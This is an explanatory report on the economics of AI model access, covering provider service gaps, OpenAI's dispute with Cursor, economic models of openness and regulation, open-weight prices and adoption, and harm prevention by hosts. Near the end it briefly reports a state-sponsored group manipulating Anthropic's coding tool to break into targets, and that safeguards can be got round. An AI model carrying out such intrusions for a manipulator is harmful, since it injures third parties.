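| Providers with more products of their own have wider service gaps | Speed, errors and usable input length in the provider's own product and through its API | Allowing for usage volume, price tier and abuse controls |
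| Assistants favour their owner's tools more when users can't see how the choice works | How often they choose those tools over equally good ones | Judging quality independently |
| Gaps widen once customers find it hard to leave | The same measurements, repeated over time | Telling neglect from a shortage of chips |
| Losses are largest where products depend most on the model | Surveys and audits by type of product | Customers differ within each type |
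| Partners and other customers get clearly different capabilities | Test scores for both groups | Getting access to the partners' models |
| Differences in access to models last longer than differences in service | How long each gap takes to close after a release | There are few cases to study |

In April 2026 nobody had systematically measured these service gaps in public data, and no such audit seems to have appeared since. Besanson suggests sending identical requests through a provider's own app and through its API at the same time of day, and repeating this for months. The comparison would still be imprecise, because an app often adds hidden instructions, search results or saved answers that the API leaves out.

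User complaints can't settle the question either. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, developers reported that Opus 4.6 had become worse, and some suspected Anthropic had moved its computing power to other projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson says the pattern fits the theory, but that a shortage of computing power or a change in what people used the model for could explain it equally well.

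### OpenAI and Cursor

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from competing developers. Although the dispute was not about fine-tuning, it shows that a firm that builds on someone else's hosted model can lose access to it.

SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner, and OpenAI gave the longest notice allowed, 76 days. It also said it wouldn't supply future models, including Astra, its most advanced.

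OpenAI's stated reason was that it couldn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms. It said that Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, replied that the company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). He added that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less". Within hours, Anthropic said that it would add computing capacity for Claude on Cursor, according to Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026).

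Programmers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) notes that this wouldn't have covered features such as autocomplete and agents that run in the cloud. OpenAI also recommended its own Codex extension.

The shutoff never happened. OpenAI extended the deadline on 12 November and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. Cursor, now called Grok Build, offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), the deal includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, and neither side disclosed the financial terms.

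Some of this fits foreclosure. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that OpenAI was using access as a competitive weapon and strengthening Codex. But if Truell's figure is right, the withdrawal would have done little to foreclose competition, because few users depended on OpenAI's models and those who did could have switched to Claude without leaving Cursor. Besanson's theory is also about a supplier quietly worsening its service, whereas OpenAI supplied Cursor for nearly four years and then announced a complete withdrawal.

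The new owner probably mattered more. SpaceX develops the Grok models, which compete with OpenAI's, and could have trained them on the outputs of OpenAI's models. The new protections on outputs suggest that OpenAI was worried about this. In June 2025, Anthropic similarly cut the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude after learning that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf.

The settlement looks like a bargain between two firms that both had something to lose. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI never explained its change of mind, and repeats TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its planned stock market listing and that SpaceX wanted to keep OpenAI's models in a product that had cost it $60 billion. Cursor also had good alternatives, which strengthen an adapter's bargaining position. It offered Grok 4.5 on every plan, and it had built its own Composer 2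 model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model made by the Chinese developer Moonshot. It may lose the option of building on Chinese models. UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* reports that Cursor told two US congressional committees it would look into phasing out Chinese open-weight models.

A small firm such as Alder has no custom contract and no wealthy owner to negotiate for it. European law wouldn't help it much either. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) observed that the EU's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them.

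## When a developer chooses to open its model

Opening a model reassures the firms that build on it, but it may help the developer's rivals. Xu and colleagues weigh these effects in a two-period model of pricing and openness (revised November 2026).

Openness can be treated as a matter of degree. A developer with a closed model can become a little more open by publishing better documentation or tuning tools, and much more open by publishing its weights under a permissive licence. In either case, it charges for each unit of use on its own servers, as Alibaba does with Qwen.

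### Staying or switching

In the first period, one developer supplies the only model, and an adapter builds an application on it. In the second period, a rival developer enters with an equally capable model, and the adapter can stay with the first developer or switch.

In the main numerical example, the adapter earns 5 for each unit of use, before paying the developer's fee. Use equals the application's quality, *Q*, so people use a better application more. Reaching that quality costs the adapter *Q*² ÷ (1 + *η*), where *η* is the model's openness. A quality of 2 costs 4 if openness is zero, and 1.6 if openness is 1.5, the highest level in the example.

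An adapter that pays a fee of *w* maximises its profit by choosing

*Q* = (1 + *η*) × (5 − *w*) ÷ 2

The developer can charge a fee of either 2.5 or 0.5. At full openness, the adapter chooses a quality of 3.13 with the high fee and 5.63 with the low one.

By the second period, the adapter has learned how the first developer's model behaves and where it fails. This makes that developer's next model cheaper to adapt by a factor of 1 + *kQ*₁, where *Q*₁ is the quality the adapter chose in the first period and *k* measures how much it learns from each unit of use.

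But the developer's openness also makes the rival's model cheaper to adapt, by a factor of 1 + *η*. For example, DeepSeek built one of its models on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, and the same tuning software supports both. A firm that had prepared its data and tests for Qwen could reuse some of that work with DeepSeek's model.

The rival always charges 0.5, and the developer has to match that in the second period to keep the adapter. The two models are then equally open and equally expensive to use, so the adapter stays if

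*kQ*₁ ≥ *η*

The adapter stays if its experience with the developer's model is worth at least as much as the help that the developer's openness gives it in switching. Greater openness increases this help, and it also increases the value of experience, because the adapter uses a more open model more and so learns more. In the range that Xu and colleagues study, the help with switching grows faster, so for each fee there is a highest level of openness at which the adapter stays. With *k* at 0.20 and a fee of 2.5, that level is 0.33. The adapter then chooses a quality of 1.67, and 0.20 × 1.67 is 0.33.

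### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

Openness always earns the developer more money in the first period. It hurts the developer only if it leads the adapter to switch, so the developer will choose either full openness or the most that still keeps the adapter. This leaves three strategies worth considering:

- **Harvest:** charge the high fee with full openness, and lose the adapter after the first period.
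- **Defend:** charge the high fee, but limit openness enough to keep the adapter.
- **Dominate:** charge the low fee, so that the adapter uses the model heavily and gains a lot of experience. The developer can then be more open than under Defend and still keep the adapter.

The table shows the developer's total profit from each strategy over the two periods, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

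| Strength of learning (*k*) | Harvest | Defend | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | **7.81** | 6.79 | 5.08 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | **7.92** | 7.16 |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | **9.00** |

Harvest is best for the developer when *k* is below 0.192, Defend between 0.192 and 0.237, and Dominate above that. These choices lead to very different outcomes for everyone else. Welfare here is the profit of all three firms plus consumer surplus.

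| *k* | Strategy | First fee | Openness | Quality, first period | Quality, second period | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13 | 14.06 (rival's model) | 154 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 7.50 | 56 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 5.14 | 12.86 | 145 |

As the adapter learns more, the developer first becomes less open and then more open. When the adapter learns little, keeping it would cost too much, so the developer might as well be fully open. When the adapter learns more, the developer becomes much more restrictive in order to keep it. When learning is stronger still, the developer becomes more open again and cuts its fee.

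The size of the fall in welfare under Defend depends heavily on the form of the economic model, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the amount. Consumer surplus grows with the square of quality, so halving quality cuts consumer surplus by three quarters.

Xu and colleagues suggest measuring how much adapters learn by randomly giving similar teams different amounts of practice with one model, then comparing what new tasks cost them on that model and on a rival's. They haven't run this experiment, so it isn't clear which strategy suits any real developer. A low fee combined with an open model might look like the Dominate strategy, but a firm might also choose this combination to promote another product.

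### The openness trap

Greater openness seems good for adapters, so a government might consider requiring it. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a transparency law for the largest AI developers, require developers to disclose information but not to make their models fully open. Xu and colleagues use a full-openness mandate as an extreme case to see how a developer would respond.

In their model, a mandate leads the adapter to use the rival in the second period, whatever the developer charges in the first. The developer then has no reason to charge a low fee to build up the adapter's experience. It charges 2.5, half of what the adapter earns per unit of use, which is the most profitable fee for a developer that considers only the current period.

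Under the mandate, a developer that already prefers Harvest wouldn't change anything. One that prefers Defend would have to open its model while charging the same fee, which raises welfare, for example from 56 to 154 when *k* is 0.20. For a developer that would otherwise choose Dominate, the mandate makes the model both more open and more expensive. The table shows what happens when *k* is 0.25.

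| | Developer's own choice | Full openness required |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.29 | 1.50 |
| First-period fee | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Quality, first period | 5.14 | 3.13 |
| Quality, second period | 12.86 | 14.06 |
| Developer's profit | 9.00 | 7.81 |
| Rival's profit | 0 | 7.03 |
| Adapter's profit | 40.50 | 35.55 |
| Consumer surplus | 95.88 | 103.76 |
| Welfare | 145.38 | 154.15 |

The adapter keeps 44% less of its revenue per unit of use in the first period, while the extra openness makes it only about 9% cheaper to reach a given quality, so it adapts the model much less. Its gain in the second period, when the rival's model is cheaper to adapt, does not make up for the loss. A rule intended to help adapters would hurt this one, although welfare would rise by about 9 because consumers and the rival gain more than the others lose.

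Xu and colleagues use the term "openness trap" only when total welfare falls, which happens if the loss in the first period is greater than the gain in the second. With *k* at 0.26, the mandate lowers welfare by 13.0 in the first period and raises it by 8.4 in the second, a net loss of 4.6.

In this example, the trap exists only when *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267. Below that range, the second-period gain outweighs the loss. Above it, a fully open developer that charged the low fee could keep the adapter, so a mandate would no longer force it to give up. With other numbers, the range would be wider or narrower, or might not exist.

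### How easily the trap disappears

The example assumes that none of the adapter's experience is useful with a rival's model, which is unrealistic. Alder, for instance, could apply what it knows about doctors' preferences to any provider's model. Xu and colleagues allow for this with a second learning rate, which measures how much experience with the developer's model helps with the rival's. The trap disappears if this rate is above about 0.005, roughly one-fiftieth of the rate for the developer's own model. Dominate is never the best strategy if the second rate exceeds about 0.018.

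Two other changes have a similar effect. A mandate never lowers welfare if openness helps the rival's model at most two-thirds as much as the example assumes. In a variant where the high fee is slightly lower, adding a running cost of 0.25 per unit of use, or 5% of the adapter's revenue, turns a loss from the mandate into a gain when *k* is 0.26.

The trap also depends on the developer being able to raise its fee. The model leaves out adapters that run the weights themselves and cloud firms that compete to host them. If openness means publishing the weights, cloud firms could undercut a fee of 2.5, as Baseten and Together AI could undercut Meta on Muse Spark Open. The fee increase is more plausible when a developer has to publish tools and documentation but can keep its weights private.

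The openness trap therefore looks like a weak argument against requiring openness. A regulator would find more use in the broader point that a developer may respond to such a rule by changing its prices.

A mandate could also help a rival enter the market. In an extension of the model where the rival pays a fixed cost to enter, the developer can stay just closed enough to make entry unprofitable and then charge 2.5 in both periods. With an entry cost of 5 and *k* at 0.20, the developer limits openness to 0.78 and earns 16.8, more than twice its profit when the rival can enter for free. Welfare is only 38, but requiring full openness would bring the rival in and raise it to 149, net of the entry cost. This foreclosure seems a stronger argument for requiring openness than the trap is against it.

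### Mergers and subsidies

Xu and colleagues use the same approach to examine two other policies. One lets the developer buy the adapter. The merged firm no longer charges itself a fee and can be fully open without the risk that the adapter will leave. But in the main version it uses only its own model, even when the rival's would be cheaper to adapt. The table compares welfare with and without a merger, using the same numbers as before.

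| *k* | Separate firms | Merged firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 154 | 112 |
| 0.20 | 56 | 169 |
| 0.25 | 145 | 203 |

The merger raises welfare when the adapter learns a lot and lowers it when the adapter learns little, because the adapter would then have been better off switching. Merged firms can also keep using rival models, as Cursor does under SpaceX. Xu and colleagues find that a merger is less harmful, or more beneficial, when the firm can and does use a rival's model for part of its work.

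The other policy, a government subsidy for each unit of an adapter's use, can backfire. In one example, the developer's low fee is 0.8 and the subsidy is 0.5. With *k* at 0.185, the developer would choose Dominate without the subsidy, and the adapter would pay 0.8 per unit. The subsidy increases the adapter's use enough that the developer prefers to charge 2.5 and restrict openness. The adapter then pays 2.0 after the subsidy and chooses a first-period quality of 2.08 instead of 3.43. This reversal happens only when *k* is between about 0.180 and 0.187. When *k* is between about 0.050 and 0.066, the subsidy instead leads the developer to open fully, and both developers, the adapter and consumers gain, before counting the cost to taxpayers.

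### What the law counts as open source

The AI Act encourages openness without requiring it. It exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation duties, but a developer that makes money from an open-source product can't use the exemption. Depending on how regulators interpret this condition, a developer that opens its model to attract paying customers for its hosting service could lose the exemption.

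People also disagree about what "open source" means for AI. Strict definitions rule out any limit on use and may require a developer to publish its training data. Many companies use the term for any model whose weights are available under a reasonably permissive licence. Muse Spark Open would not meet a strict definition because Meta places a condition on reselling access to it, and a model with secret training data might not meet one either.

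The definition of openness affects what developers release. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer et al., 2025) studies this by adding a regulator to the revenue-sharing game between a developer and an adapter. The details here come from an earlier draft, *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*.

In this economic model, the developer chooses a level of openness between 0 and 1. The regulator sets an openness threshold and penalizes any developer below it. For a closed developer, the penalty represents the cost of the legal duties that an open-source model avoids. Greater openness makes the AI model cheaper to adapt, but the developer loses more in revenue than it gains in reputation.

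Imagine a model that earns $100 million a year, of which the developer receives half. Opening it completely would cost the developer its $50 million share, plus $100 million for documenting and releasing the model safely. It would gain $10 million from its reputation and save $1 million on hosting, so the net cost would be $139 million. If the threshold is three-tenths of the way to full openness, complying costs about three-tenths of that, or $42 million. The developer will open its model that far only if the penalty is greater. (This ignores any improvement that the adapter makes.)

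With a penalty of $20 million, the developer would keep the model closed and pay the penalty. The rule would make the developer poorer, and it would also hurt the adapter, because the developer would bargain for a larger share of the revenue. A demanding definition of openness combined with a heavy penalty can even lead the developer to withdraw the model.

If the regulator lowered the threshold to one-tenth, complying would cost only $14 million, and the same penalty would be enough. The cost of complying also rises with the quality of the model, so a penalty that persuades the developer of a mediocre model to open it may be too small to persuade the developer of a leading one.

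When the penalty is high enough, the effects depend on how good the model is before anyone adapts it:

- **Weak model:** Some rules make both firms better off. The adapter improves the model much more once it is open, and the prospect of a penalty gives the developer a larger share of the revenue in bargaining.
- **Strong model:** The adapter gains and improves the model more, but the developer loses revenue that it could have earned by staying closed.

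Qiu and colleagues conclude that regulators should adjust the threshold and penalty as models improve. They suggest basing the penalty on features such as a model's performance.

The example probably overstates the cost of open release because it assumes that documenting and releasing the model costs $100 million, as much as the model earns before anyone adapts it. Without that expense, opening the model completely would cost the developer $39 million, and the $20 million penalty would be more than enough at the three-tenths threshold. Qiu and colleagues' finding that developers of strong models tend to stay closed depends partly on this expense.

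### What developers appear to gain

Developers have released many models openly without legal pressure. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates why, using data from the hosting site Hugging Face. The data cover 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team between July 2023 and October 2025. The paper counts how many developers built on each model each month.

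They also scored each model 0, 0.5 or 1 on six criteria for openness: its weights, licence, training data, architecture, how easily others can tune it, and how easily others can run it. The overall score is the average.

More open models generally attracted more adapters. For a model of median quality, the estimates imply that going from half to full marks on one openness criterion would attract roughly 40% more adapters. The effect is weaker for better models and negative for the best models in the data. Jamison and Yu suggest this is because few people have the computers to run a large model themselves, which makes its openness less valuable.

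They also found that attracting another 100 adapters was associated with a 0.05 increase in the quality of a developer's next model, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a large increase compared with the median model's score of about 0.17. A developer can learn from the bugs that adapters report and from the data and methods they publish. But a popular model may also bring in money and staff that help the developer build a better successor, and 62 pairs of successive models are too few to separate these explanations convincingly.

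The researchers then assumed that each developer had chosen the level of openness that was best for it, and worked backwards to find what it must have gained. They estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its costs, so developers must expect most of the return later, from better models and more users. Of the four developers they examined separately, only Qwen had an immediate benefit clearly above zero, which fits with the cloud business of its parent company, Alibaba.

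These estimates are fragile. Nobody can observe the cost of openness directly, so Jamison and Yu calculated it by assuming that each adapter was worth 2.5 to the developer in the short run. When they used that cost to estimate an adapter's short-run value, they got 0.03. Repeating the calculation with each new value didn't produce a stable answer. Starting from 1 or 5 changed the numbers greatly, but immediate benefits still couldn't explain how open the models were.

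The remaining motive also may not be the one they describe, because their method could count a developer's wish to gain prestige or weaken a competitor as expected long-term value.

Some of the openness scores look wrong too. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 has the permissive MIT licence, which earns full marks under the scoring rules, but the model received only half marks. Mistral Large's six marks average 0.33, but the paper lists its score as 0.42.

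Most importantly, every model in the data has public weights, so the study can't show why a developer decides to publish them. It can still help explain why a developer that publishes weights also chooses a more permissive licence or discloses more about its training data.

Jamison and Yu find that openness declines as models approach the frontier, which is consistent with how OpenAI and Meta have treated their best models. A developer with a leading model has more to lose by opening it, because customers will pay more to use it.

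### Misuse is missing from all three models

None of these studies counts the harm that a modified model can do to other people. In Xu and colleagues' model, anything that makes adaptation cheaper benefits the application's users, and nobody else is affected. The marketing firm that writes fake reviews would count as a successful adapter, and its victims wouldn't appear. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a full assessment of a mandate would have to include safety.

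Qiu and colleagues account for a developer's spending on safety before an open release, but not for the damage that could follow if that spending fails. They too say that a regulator would need to consider safety risks. Jamison and Yu count imitation by competitors as a drawback of openness, but they leave out misuse. The omission matters less in their study because they aim to explain developers' choices, not to judge whether those choices benefit society.

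Accounting for harm from misuse could reverse some of the results. In Xu and colleagues' example, requiring full openness raises welfare by about 9 when *k* is 0.25, so the mandate would make society worse off if the extra openness caused more than 9 of additional harm. When *k* is 0.20, the gain is about 98, so the harm would have to be more than ten times as great. Harm that would also have occurred with a less open model should not count against the mandate.

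## What open weights have done to prices, use and entry

Customers have been able to choose cheaper open models for several years. Researchers have data on how many did and what they paid, but weaker evidence on how many firms entered the market as a result.

### Prices and use in 2025

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studies OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models run by more than 60 firms. From May to September 2025, Nagle and Yue recorded how many tokens each model processed and the lowest price any host charged for it. They added each model's scores on public tests. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market.

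Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue. Their average price, weighted by use, was $1.86 per million input tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models, an eightfold difference. The study's headline figure is sixfold because it is an average of weekly price ratios.

The open models that customers used scored about 90% as high as the closed ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The best open model took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed one on this test in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks a year later.

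Much of the price gap between open and closed models depends on who can sell each model. Only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5, while 16 hosts competed to sell DeepSeek-V3. Amazon and Google sold Claude Sonnet 4 at the same price as Anthropic, so the extra sellers brought no price competition.

Few customers chose an open model even when it was cheaper and scored higher. The open model Qwen 235B beat GPT-4.1 on science questions and coding for less than a tenth of the price, yet GPT-4.1 was used far more. Open models were generally used 63% to 88% less than closed models with similar prices and scores, although this estimate isn't statistically significant in some versions of the calculation.

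### Where the $25 billion figure comes from

For each week of summer 2025, Nagle and Yue checked whether each closed model had an open rival that scored higher and cost less. If it did, they calculated spending as if all of the closed model's use had moved to the rival. Total spending would have fallen by 71% in the median case. Applying that percentage to an estimated $35.1 billion market gives savings of $24.8 billion a year. Other assumptions gave savings from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

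The calculation assumes that OpenRouter's customers resemble everyone else, that test scores capture all the quality customers care about, and that switching is free. It also assumes that hosts of open models could handle several times as much traffic without raising prices. Nagle and Yue argue that people who choose OpenRouter are probably more willing to switch than most, which would make the true saving larger than estimated. The other assumptions probably make the estimate too high.

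Most of the saving would be a transfer from closed developers to their customers. Welfare would rise only if customers got better results, used models more, or moved to models that cost less to run. Some of the saving doesn't require open weights, because many customers could switch to a newer, cheaper closed model.

Nagle and Yue also estimated how much more users of open models would pay if those models disappeared and users had to switch to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. The increase was only $350 million to $1.23 billion a year, assuming the prices of closed models stayed the same. If closed developers responded to the loss of competition by raising their prices 5%, their existing customers would pay about $1.7 billion more.

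### Why customers may be right to pay more

Suppose Alder uses 2,000 tokens for each doctor's note. At the average prices above, a closed model costs about 0.37 cents a note and an open one about 0.05 cents. If a doctor needs a minute, worth $2, to correct a mistake, the open model stops being cheaper once it makes one more mistake than the closed model in about every 600 notes. Alder can't tell from scores on science questions whether the open model will make that many extra mistakes.

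Customers may also want an established supplier they can hold legally responsible, or worry about the security of an unfamiliar host. Changing models also costs money, as Kim's count of rewritten code suggests. Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that Nagle accepts that these switching costs are real and that the $25 billion figure leaves them out.

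Other customers are mistaken. Some haven't noticed that a better and cheaper model exists, and some believe using an open model makes their data public, though Birch's data never leaves its own machines. Nagle and Yue can't say how much of the gap comes from mistakes rather than good reasons.

### How far behind open models are now

The 2025 figures for use are already out of date. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, found that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese firms had built seven of them. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but this figure is a count of traffic. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that the head of Kong, a software company, attributed the shift to the price of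 flagship models.

The price difference looks smaller near the frontier. Mozilla found that the best open model cost 60% as much as the closed leader and scored within three points of it. The same open model cost 30% as much as Claude Fable 5 and scored within two points of it. These are list prices for hosted use, so they aren't directly comparable with Nagle and Yue's averages.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the performance gap as the time since a public closed model first reached the best open model's score. On 3 December, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows every day until someone releases a better open model.

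The research group Epoch AI lists its own estimates in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested skill at computer security for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Source | Date | What it measures | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
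| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 3 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, best American open model (Amazon's Ergo) | 6 months |

The gap therefore depends on the skill. It also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public benchmark questions, deliberately or not. All these figures may understate the lead of closed developers, which often have stronger unreleased models. The narrow gap also shortens the time before anyone can modify a model with a given ability, which affects security.

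### Derivatives and new firms

A derivative is a model made from another, for example by fine-tuning it or converting it to a smaller format. By August 2026, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, about 2.6 times as many as for Meta's models, according to Constellation Research. Google's models had 82,506. People were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. Alibaba itself counts more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives in total, according to Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google*.

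These counts show that many people modify models, but they don't show that many firms have entered the market. Unsloth, the third-largest source of base models on Hugging Face, mostly repackages other developers' models. A firm may also upload dozens of experiments or keep its only successful version private. Most of the activity involves small models. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of downloads where the size is known, and those above 100 billion for about 1%, according to theCUBE Research.

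Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July, sets out a coalition's case for open weights. The signers wrote that startups, universities and public bodies could build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. They expected competition to spread to cloud services, chips and applications, and they expected customers to avoid lock-in. They admitted that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They asked policymakers to avoid early restrictions and to fund computing power and shared data.

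The letter contains no data on prices or entry, and many signers would profit from wider use of open models. Shepard (2026) points out that wider use could raise chip sales for firms like Nvidia. Microsoft rents out the computers that run such models. Constantin (2026) counted 25 signers on the first day, none of them OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic is not on the final list of more than 270 signers.

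The International AI Safety Reports (Bengio et al.) conclude more cautiously that open weights help more firms enter the market for applications, but that the effect on competition among developers is uncertain.

Suppose training a model costs $200 million, and the developer earns $40 million a month above running costs until a free model matches its own. The developer loses $80 million if that takes three months and makes $80 million if it takes seven. Free models could therefore discourage new developers as well as lower prices. The example exaggerates the problem, because many customers in the 2025 data stayed with a closed model after an open one overtook it.

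Open weights can also make it cheaper to become a developer, as when Cursor built Composer 2 from a Moonshot model. The newsletter Interconnects counts only four substantial providers of closed models and many more providers of open ones. But it calls adoption of the open models "brutally concentrated", which means many developers have entered without attracting many users.

### Relying on a few generous firms

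People and firms that adapt open-weight models depend on a few developers to keep publishing them. Between late 2023 and March 2026, the share of new derivatives based on Meta's Llama fell from about 40% to about 10%, according to the newsletter Technically, while Alibaba's Qwen became the base for most of them. If Alibaba stopped publishing models, its users would keep their copies but would need another source of improvements. A firm that can't use Chinese models is already worse off, since Amazon's Ergo is about three months further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

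Running the best open models is also expensive. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. A small firm that must keep its data on its own machines therefore faces a larger performance gap than the table shows. According to nocode.tech, an earlier Mozilla survey found that 51% of teams using open models got their product into live use, compared with 63% of those using closed ones. The difference may reflect the work of running a model, but hobbyists and early experiments may also be more common among users of open models.

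Whether free releases can last depends on who pays for training. Competition among hosts leaves developers little revenue, so they need another source of income, such as Alibaba's cloud business, and their plans may change. A Meta researcher quoted in Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* said that large companies release open models mostly for publicity, and that such a decision "can change next week". Meta's own move to closed models in April and back to open ones in August supports the second claim.

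Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, argues that open weights discourage investment in the most advanced models. Stout (2026) replies in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that Linux, which is free, moved profits to other products without stopping investment. The comparison is imperfect because many firms could each contribute a little to Linux, while one developer usually has to pay for a whole training run before earning anything.

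Stout also doubts that a developer could give models away to ruin its rivals and then raise prices enough to recover the cost. The developer's old weights would still be free, which supports this view. But old weights fall behind within months, so the developer could stop publishing new ones and charge for its next model. Stout's argument is stronger if several other developers are still releasing models.

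### Separating control from quality

The price gap between open and closed models doesn't prove that control over modification raises prices, because closed models are also usually better, come from better-known firms and have fewer sellers. If a licence let any firm host a model but none modify it, competition among hosts would probably still lower the price. Nagle and Yue's data can't show whether control over modification raises prices, because the data leave out fine-tuned models.

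One useful test would compare how much more closed providers and hosts of similar open models charge for a tuned model than for the standard version. Suppose a closed provider charges 50% more and the hosts charge 10% more. Each percentage compares two versions of the same model, so differences in quality between the base models matter much less. If the cost of keeping a tuned model ready were also similar, the provider's control over tuning would be the most likely explanation for the 40-percentage-point difference.

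When a developer publishes the weights of a model it previously sold only through hosted access, researchers could also test whether the model's price then falls faster than the prices of closed models of similar age and quality. This would measure the combined effect of losing control over hosting and modification.

OpenAI's withdrawal of fine-tuning could better isolate the effect of control over modification. Under the 60-day rule OpenAI applied on 2 July 2026, a firm that had last used a tuned model 55 days earlier could still order tuning, but a firm that had last used one 65 days earlier could not. The two firms were probably similar in other ways. If the firms that lost access then paid more for work of the same quality, perhaps by moving to a larger model, control over modification would be the likely cause. OpenAI has the billing records for this comparison, but it would also need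 to know how well each firm's product worked. The result would apply to occasional users of tuning, and heavy users such as Alder might lose much more.

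## Who spends on safety, and who bears the harm

Cheaper models get more use, and some of that use hurts people who had no say in it. A developer that controls its model can prevent part of this harm, but it has a financial reason to do so only if it bears some of the cost.

### Adding harm to the rental example

The earlier comparison of renting, selling and giving a product away left out harm to third parties. Renting produced a total surplus of 7,500 from 100 user-periods (a user-period is one customer using the product for one period), selling produced 7,750 from 110, and giving the product away produced 10,000 from 200.

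Suppose every user-period does the same harm to outsiders, and only a firm that rents out its model can prevent any of it, for example by monitoring its customers. If the firm prevents all the harm, renting is better than selling once the harm exceeds 250 ÷ 110, or about 2.3 per user-period. The average surplus from renting is much larger, at 75 per user-period. If the firm prevents only half the harm, the threshold rises to 250 ÷ 60, or about 4.2.

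| Share of harm the host prevents | Renting beats selling if harm per user-period exceeds | Renting beats giving the product away if it exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.3 | 12.5 |
| Half | 4.2 | 16.7 |
| A tenth | 12.5 | 22.7 |
| None | 25 | 25 |

In the bottom row, renting wins only because its high price keeps people from using the product.

Real harm is less evenly spread, since a few customers cause most of it. A host that can identify these customers does better than the table suggests, because it loses few good uses by refusing them. But hosts fail to identify some of them. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned investors in October 2026, before its planned stock market listing, that people may get round its safeguards and that its checks on customers vary with how they reach its models. It gave the example of a Chinese state-sponsored group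 that manipulated Anthropic's coding tool in 2025 to try to break into about 30 targets, and succeeded with a few. Anthropic detected the group, which it could not have done if the group had run a downloaded model.

Prevention also costs money. Suppose the harm is 5 per user-period, or 500 in total, and the firm, as host, can prevent all of it by spending 200 on monitoring. Renting with monitoring is worth 7,300 to society, compared with 7,200 for selling. Renting without monitoring is worth only 7,000, so society would be better off if the firm had sold the product and given up control. The firm will pay for monitoring only if it would otherwise bear at least about 40% of the harm.

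### Too much control or too little

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* assumes that a developer maximizes its profit minus the share of the harm it bears. If this share is small, the developer may publish a model it should have hosted. For example, suppose the developer would earn $90 million by hosting a model and $100 million by publishing it, because publishing would bring customers to its other products. Hosting would cause $20 million of harm, and publishing would cause $80 million. The developer will publish unless it bears more than a sixth of the harm.

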